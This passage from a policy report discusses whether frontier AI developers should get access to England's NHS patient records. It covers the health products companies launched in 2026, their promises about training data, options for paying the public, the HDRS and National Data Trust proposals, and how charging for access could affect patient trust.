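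Groups of volunteers also contain few people with rare diseases. At the rate found in England, a group of 500,000 would include about 11 people with Takayasu arteritis. Researchers can recruit patients with a known rare disease through specialist clinics, but not people whose disease nobody has yet recognised. The case for needing a model trained on national health records is strongest for these people, and the model could still stay inside the secure environment.

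### What developers promise about health data

Between January and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity each launched an AI health product in the United States that can connect to people's medical records. Christakis's *The health AI agent rush* compares the five products and finds that every company promised not to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products, on this health data. The companies also keep health conversations separate from ordinary chats.

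The promise offers limited protection. Christakis points out that a company could still use the data to analyse or improve its product, and that Amazon says it trains on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information". A company can change its privacy policy at any time. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover the records once a user has connected them to one of these consumer products. The promise also does not cover people who describe symptoms in an ordinary chat, and OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week.

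The companies evidently believe they can sell a useful health assistant without training on the records that users connect. This is some evidence that frontier models do not need health records, but the companies may have promised not to train on users' records because customers would otherwise stay away. The promise would not stop any of them from signing a separate agreement with a government for de-identified records.

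No frontier developer is publicly known to have obtained a whole country's patient records for training, though negotiations would probably be private. Google's earlier deals involved individual hospital groups. Five Microsoft researchers co-wrote the Comet study, but Epic limits the pooled records and the tools built on them to health systems that contribute data. Nothing suggests that Meta received patient data in return for the published weights that Foresight's team used.

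### Forms of payment

If a developer did obtain national records, the public could share in the benefit in several ways. Keep Our NHS Public (2024), a campaign group, found that a former NHS centre for data partnerships had listed payments for access and free or discounted products among its options. Other proposals include royalties, shared ownership or a public model.

| Return | What the public gets | Main weakness |
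|---|---|---|
| Access fee | Money whether or not the product succeeds | A fee that only covers costs does not rise if the product earns billions |
| Royalty | Income that grows with sales | Nobody can easily tell how much of a general model's income comes from the records |
| Part-ownership of the body that sells access | A share of any surplus | Private co-owners profit from access to patients' data |
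| Free use by the health service | Tools that can help patients directly | The service may depend on the product by the time the free period ends |
| Publicly owned model | Control over its use, and all the income | The public pays the full cost and bears the risk of failure |

A royalty is hard to set for a frontier model. England's coded records amount to about 17 billion tokens by the earlier estimate, or 0.1% of the training data for a model trained on 17 trillion. If the model earned £10 billion a year, a royalty based on that share would be £10 million. But if 5% of the income came from health questions, the government could argue that the records contributed to £500 million of it. The developer could reply that most of those answers came from public medical texts. Neither side could prove its figure without retraining the model with the records left out. A health-record model avoids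 most of this argument because it is trained entirely on patients' records.

### Two plans for the money

The government is already building HDRS, which will charge for access. According to HDR UK's *A defining moment*, it has backing of up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust. Melanie Ivarsson, its chief executive, told the Lords committee that the company intends to support itself and that its charges will cover the full cost of the service. HDRS has not decided whether to claim intellectual property in what researchers produce. Its board will decide, with the agreement of the health department and the Treasury.

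Ivarsson also said that HDRS's position as of June was to permit AI training on health data only inside closed secure environments, with all activity audited and outputs reviewed before release. This would rule out sending the records to a developer's own data centre, but it leaves open whether a trained model would count as an output that HDRS could release. HDRS is currently funding more conventional research. In December 2026 it announced £7.2 million for eleven projects on conditions such as cancer, dementia and heart disease, alongside 43 projects to improve research infrastructure.

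The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, had proposed a different structure in *A New National Purpose* (Kakkad, Mökander and colleagues, 2024). Its National Data Trust would be a commercial company, owned 70% by the government and the NHS and 30% by private investors. The trust would arrange access to the records for a fee without holding them itself, and would either reinvest any surplus or share it among its owners and the organisations that supplied data. Investors could get lower prices but not exclusive access.

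According to the proposal, a company outside the public sector could keep its income from one year to the next, pay competitive salaries and avoid frequent reorganisation. But private investors are expected to supply half of the initial £200 million to £300 million for 30% of the shares. They would presumably want something in return for the difference, most likely cheaper access to the data. The proposal lists public concern about a private company selling access to health data as a risk.

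### Whether charging weakens trust

Blackwood and Ivarsson say that patients accept commercial use if it serves the public good and returns value to the health system. The surveys described earlier show less support when technology companies are involved. Support may depend largely on where the money goes. Zubir Ahmed, then the health innovation minister, said in Digital Health News' *UK should make money from NHS patient data, says health minister* (2025) that the country should use its health data for the "benefit of the Treasury coffers" as well as for patients. Money that goes to the Treasury may not reach the health service, so this would not clearly meet patients' condition that the health system benefit.

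Charging too little is also a risk. In *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS* (2026), a guide by staff at northern hospital trusts, Olajide, Leo and colleagues warn that NHS organisations could undervalue their data and weaken one another's position by pricing it inconsistently. A developer could then approach the hospital that asked for least. The University of Liverpool's *UK’s £600 Million Health Data Research Service could unlock great benefits* (2026) argues that HDRS should treat data as long-term infrastructure, put quality ahead of quick income and share the benefits fairly between regions.

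A body that depends on fees has a reason to approve paying customers, and a frontier developer could pay more than almost any other. medConfidential says that HDRS has funding for only five years, which would add to the pressure to approve such customers. In *HDRS could be good* (2026), the group asks the service not to process data on anyone who has opted out of research. By doing so, HDRS would lose some coverage, and possibly some customers, but it would show patients that income does not override their refusal.

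HDRS may not need money from frontier developers. Kakkad and colleagues identify clinical trials as the most lucrative market and estimate that a unified trials service could bring in more than £250 million a year. Drug companies mainly want help finding suitable patients and following their health. According to *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service*, a paper from their trade association, the ABPI, timely access and reliable linkage between datasets most influence where they place research that uses health data. HDRS could sell trial services and access to linked data from inside a secure environment, without letting anyone train a general-purpose model on the records.
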